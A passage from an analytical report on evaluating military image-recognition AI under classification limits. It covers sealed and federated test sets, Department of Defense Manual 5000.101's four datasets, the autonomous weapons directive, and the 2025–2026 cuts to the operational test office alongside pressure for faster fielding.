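A shared archive would make such pooling easier. The Pentagon relies on the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit contractor, to manage its raw test data. The reorganisation ended the institute's staff support, and the letter says test officials then went about two months without access to the central data. GAO asks whether the department should build its own repository.

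Pooled images are of limited use without records of place, sensor and date. Security officers may remove these details before releasing an image to another programme, since a location can be more sensitive than the picture. A tester who doesn't know which images share a site can only split them at random into training and test sets, which gives an in-distribution score. Without the year and region of each image, the FMoW team could not have found the sharp drop in accuracy on images from Africa.

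Codes can preserve part of this information. If every image from one place carries the label "site 17", a tester can hold out the whole site without knowing where it is. She still can't judge whether site 17 resembles the theatre where the system will be used, so she also needs broad descriptions such as "forest, winter, 30-degree viewing angle". Security officers may be more willing to release those than coordinates, though a rare combination of details could still reveal the location.

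Outsiders can't repeat a classified test. The MSTAR images are public, so Shaya could show that networks recognise the vehicles in them partly from the surrounding ground. The same flaw in a classified dataset might mislead its users for years. A second cleared team from another service could do much of an outsider's work if it gets the images, the model and the code, and is free to report a bad result. Even then, only one team would be looking for flaws that anyone could look for in a public dataset.

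In a memo described in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), the department blames outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction" and plans a pilot in which AI helps manage them. If the pilot speeds up declassification, old test images whose sensors and locations no longer need to be secret could become public, as MSTAR did in the 1990s.

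### What a sealed test set protects

One clear benefit of secrecy is that developers can't tune a model to images they never see. Suppose a developer scores 20 versions of a detector on the same 400 public images, and each version has a true accuracy of 80 per cent. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 84 per cent by luck. Its expected score on a new sealed set is still 80 per cent.

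Real versions share many errors, which makes the effect smaller. Models kept almost the same ranking on ImageNet-V2, a remake of a heavily used public test, so ordinary tuning may do limited harm. But a contractor whose payment depends on the score has a stronger incentive to tune to the test.

Keeping test images secret protects a test less each time it is used. If testers return every score, a developer can submit 20 versions of a model and pick the one that scored highest, which may only have been lucky, without seeing any of the images. Testers can reveal less by limiting the number of attempts and returning less detail. A score on 400 images has 401 possible values, while a pass or fail has only two. But a developer who learns only that its model failed will have trouble fixing it, so testers could release some of the images the model got wrong for training and replace them in the test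 with new ones.

A sealed test set can also contain labelling errors that the developer is unable to challenge. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will score 95 per cent, so someone independent of the developer and the original labellers should relabel a sample. A sealed set from the developer's own test range still measures only in-distribution performance.

### Sending the model instead of the images

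Hospitals face a similar problem, because privacy rules restrict the sharing of patients' images. Developers can still get external validation by sending the model to the hospital, an arrangement known as federated evaluation. The developer supplies the finished model and the software it needs. The hospital runs the model on its own labelled images and returns only scores and counts.

Scores and counts are enough to calculate overall accuracy. If three hospitals report 84, 70 and 91 per cent on 300, 200 and 100 images, the total is

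(252 + 140 + 91) / 600 = 80.5%

Testing on all 600 images together would have given the same figure. The separate scores also show the tester how much the model's performance varies between sites, but she can't regroup the results later. If she suspects that one make of scanner caused the 70 per cent score, she has to ask every hospital to run the test again and split the results by scanner.

The same arrangement could work between classified networks, and it would reduce the review work, because a security officer can check a table of 30 numbers much faster than 10,000 images. The table still needs checking, because a low score for one type of target is itself secret information that an adversary would want.

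A model may be harder to move between networks than its test scores. It can memorise some of its training images, so an army may have to classify it as highly as its training data. In that case, the army can't move a model trained on highly classified imagery to a less classified network, and perhaps can't share it with an ally. Each new version of the software also needs security approval before it can go onto a classified network, which takes time. If the model fails there because of a wrong setting, the engineers who could recognise the fault may not have clearance to see the images.

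Scores for small groups are also difficult to report. A hospital may withhold a score based on very few patients because it could identify someone. An army may withhold a score on 12 images of a rare launcher because an enemy could learn something even from the number of images. Both precautions are reasonable, but the worst-performing group is often small, so the results could leave it out.

Federated evaluation therefore looks most practical between networks at the same level of secrecy, when both sides agree on the conditions and metrics beforehand. It also needs confirmed labels, which military networks often lack.

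### The four datasets in Manual 5000.101

The most detailed US rules on test data are in Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024. The manual distinguishes four datasets.

| Dataset | Source | Does the developer have it? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | real data, synthetic data or both | yes | fitting the model |
| Validation | same population as the training data | yes | tuning the model's settings |
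| Test | may be the same population again | yes, shared with testers | assessing the finished model |
| Independent test | representative of operations, with new out-of-distribution examples | no | operational evaluation |

The shared test set corresponds to the held-out data in most civilian papers. The independent set combines a sealed test with something like external validation, since it must contain both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. According to the manual, the independent set should also grow over time, which suits testing against an opponent who keeps changing tactics.

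Other provisions also follow civilian practice. Testers must receive the training data and the model's technical specifications, which they need to tell whether an image is out-of-distribution. Each dataset and model gets a card that describes its origin and limits. Test plans must take into account that repeated training on the same data can produce different models, as it did with the networks trained on simulated radar images. Programmes must monitor for changes in the data after fielding and state in advance what will trigger new tests.

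The manual doesn't specify how many out-of-distribution examples the independent set needs or how different they must be. The proportion of these examples can change the overall score a great deal, as with the mixes of desert and forest images, so a programme could include only a few, report a high average and still comply.

The manual requires the independent set to have "no common instance" with the developer's data. Read literally, this rules out reusing the same image but not using the next frame of the same video, or a photograph of the same truck an hour later. Such near-duplicates inflate scores, so testers would do better to keep all the data from any one vehicle, flight or site in only one of the two sets. The manual also allows the independent set to be synthetic, real or both, so a programme could apparently comply with synthetic images alone, even though simulated radar images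 match real ones poorly.

The manual suggests judging whether a test set is adequate by measuring how similar it is to the training data and by finding which combinations of features occur in operations but are missing from the set. The second measure resembles the CODEX tool's search for untested combinations. Similarity is a weaker guide, because shift detectors have been poor indicators of accuracy.

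The manual names accuracy, precision and recall as metrics, and it calls for evidence of performance across the whole range of operating conditions. But it sets no minimum for the worst condition and doesn't require a separate score for it. A single threshold would make little sense for a manual that covers everything from sonar to drones. But the manual could easily require tests of all these systems to report separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar images, along with the lowest score for any condition and the number of images used to calculate that lowest score.

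The rules focus on supervised learning. They exclude reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and generative AI until test procedures for these mature. They cover a classifier that labels vehicles in satellite images, but probably not a generative model that answers an analyst's question about the same images, even if the analyst uses the answer in the same way as the classifier's labels.

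### Guidebooks, the weapons directive and open tools

The Pentagon's instructions and manuals set out what programmes must do, and its guidebooks explain how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing of AI-enabled systems. A September companion on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) includes the directive on autonomous weapons among the policies it covers. Both guidebooks place testing at a stage when engineers can still change a model cheaply, which is also when civilian developers test. But the guidebooks are only advice and can't close the manual's gaps, so a contractor can still follow every requirement in the manual and report a reassuring average.

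The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires evidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. This goes beyond most civilian testing, where nobody is trying to defeat the model, and is closer to red teaming or the time-ordered malware tests. Under the directive, each programme decides how much the adversary knows, how long it has to adapt and how many attempts it gets. Results for the same detector could differ greatly depending on whether the red team has one afternoon or nine months.

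The directive also applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so a tool that just sorts images for analysts may fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition needs updating so that the Pentagon can treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. A perception error early in that chain can matter as much as one inside a missile.

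In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, described in Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. It also requires agencies to test their AI systems for security and reliability. The deadline for the update passed in early September, and no new version appears to have been published.

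The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office supports testing through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a collection of open-source tools for testing image models. Testers can use them to look for gaps in a dataset, apply simulated changes such as blur, and run adversarial attacks. Outsiders can use the tools to check a method, as they can with the code that accompanies civilian benchmarks, but they can't check a result on classified images. The tools also can't determine which terrain or season matters to a tester's unit.

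Britain puts more weight on personal responsibility. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), covers AI systems from planning through to use and makes named senior officers responsible for how their parts of the organisation use AI. This helps in secret work, because someone with clearance has to answer for results that the public can't see. But the officer can judge only the risks that appear in the test report, and an average in that report can mislead her.

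### Criticism of defence testing

Several of the manual's requirements address problems that critics had already identified. Brown and colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory found in 2021 that defence projects often ignored good practice in evaluating models. The manual now requires some of that practice, including separating training, validation and test data. There seem to be no public figures on how many programmes have built an independent test dataset.

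The manual also requires testers to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it, which addresses the National Academies committee's complaint about measuring accuracy in isolation. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) likewise warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. An analyst who has stopped trusting a detector after many false alarms may ignore its correct alerts too, even if its recall is high.

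Seif and colleagues raise the more basic objection that many civilian test methods are inadequate for defence programmes because the developer and the government tester belong to separate organisations. A civilian researcher usually has the model, the training data and the test data on one computer. The manual tries to address this by letting testers help write access to data and trained models into contracts. That will work for new contracts, but a programme whose existing contract lacks such a clause may have to pay for access.

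### The test office after the 2025 cuts

The operational test office wrote the manual and must approve any departure from it by programmes on the office's oversight list. In May 2025 the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) ordered the office cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, arguing that it had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of good systems to troops.

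Figures for the size of the cut differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives GAO's count of 126 civilian positions beforehand, 106 of them filled. The posts in GAO's staffing table add up to 89, perhaps because it leaves out some that disappeared, and an official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians. By any of these counts, the cut removed most of the office's civilian posts, though the office has since regained some.

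The loss of expertise may matter more than the number of staff lost. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both, and Breaking Defense lists electronic warfare among the gaps. A tester needs to understand both statistics and the sensor to recognise that a contractor's "out-of-distribution" set from the next valley hardly differs from its other desert images.

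A rule about hidden test data is weak if nobody outside the programme checks that the data exist, and many programmes are outside the test office's oversight. As of February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 efforts on a Pentagon acquisition route for rapid prototyping and fielding, according to the Office of Senator Warren. The manual applies to both classified and unclassified programmes, but GAO asks whether explicit rules are needed to ensure that the test office oversees classified programmes at all.

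The public can see less than before. The office's annual reports used to describe the problems it had found, and the law requires an unclassified version. The letter from Congress says that all the unclassified reports had disappeared from the office's website by 31 July 2026, and asks why.

### Faster fielding and the future of the manual

The manual still appears to be in force. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, the test office's page on the series, still listed it in March 2026, and there is no sign of a cancellation. The Pentagon was also still adding test manuals that year, including the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect in February.

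The current rules may change soon. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E promises to overhaul test policy and manuals, and wants to greatly reduce or even end the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Combining tests could save scarce flights and reveal problems earlier. But if contractors and operational testers share all their images, no sealed test set remains. DOT&E could get most of the benefit by sharing the data from joint flights and holding back a few sites and vehicles.

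The pressure for speed comes from the department's leadership. Its AI strategy of January 2026 includes test and evaluation among possible "blockers" and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The independent dataset is a requirement of a manual, not a statute, so the board could presumably waive it. The strategy also calls for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Many of those are generative models, which the manual doesn't cover.

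Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that the department now treats barriers, including testing, as "operational risks". He has a point, since troops who wait two years for a useful detector may die without it. But a board that counts only days of delay can't tell whether testers are waiting for a signature or for images from a season missing from their data.

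Responsibility for testing may move as well. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a September 2026 plan for a new autonomous warfare command and a purchasing process that stresses rapid testing. A Senate bill would give authority over operational tests to a similar command. Its testers would know the users' needs well, but the command would be judging systems it also wanted to field.

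On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that when one part of the department has cleared a system or a test result, others must use the existing documents to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. Approvers must also grant interim permission when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. The requirement to reuse documents would help with pooling evidence about shift, because programmes would have to use each other's results.

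The same threat can produce different data for a perception system, though. An identical drone might appear against a clear desert sky at one base and low over a snowy forest at another. The memo allows a weapons safety review to be repeated if a material change creates a new risk. If approvers count new terrain and weather as material changes, they can reuse the desert results and order a short test in the forest.
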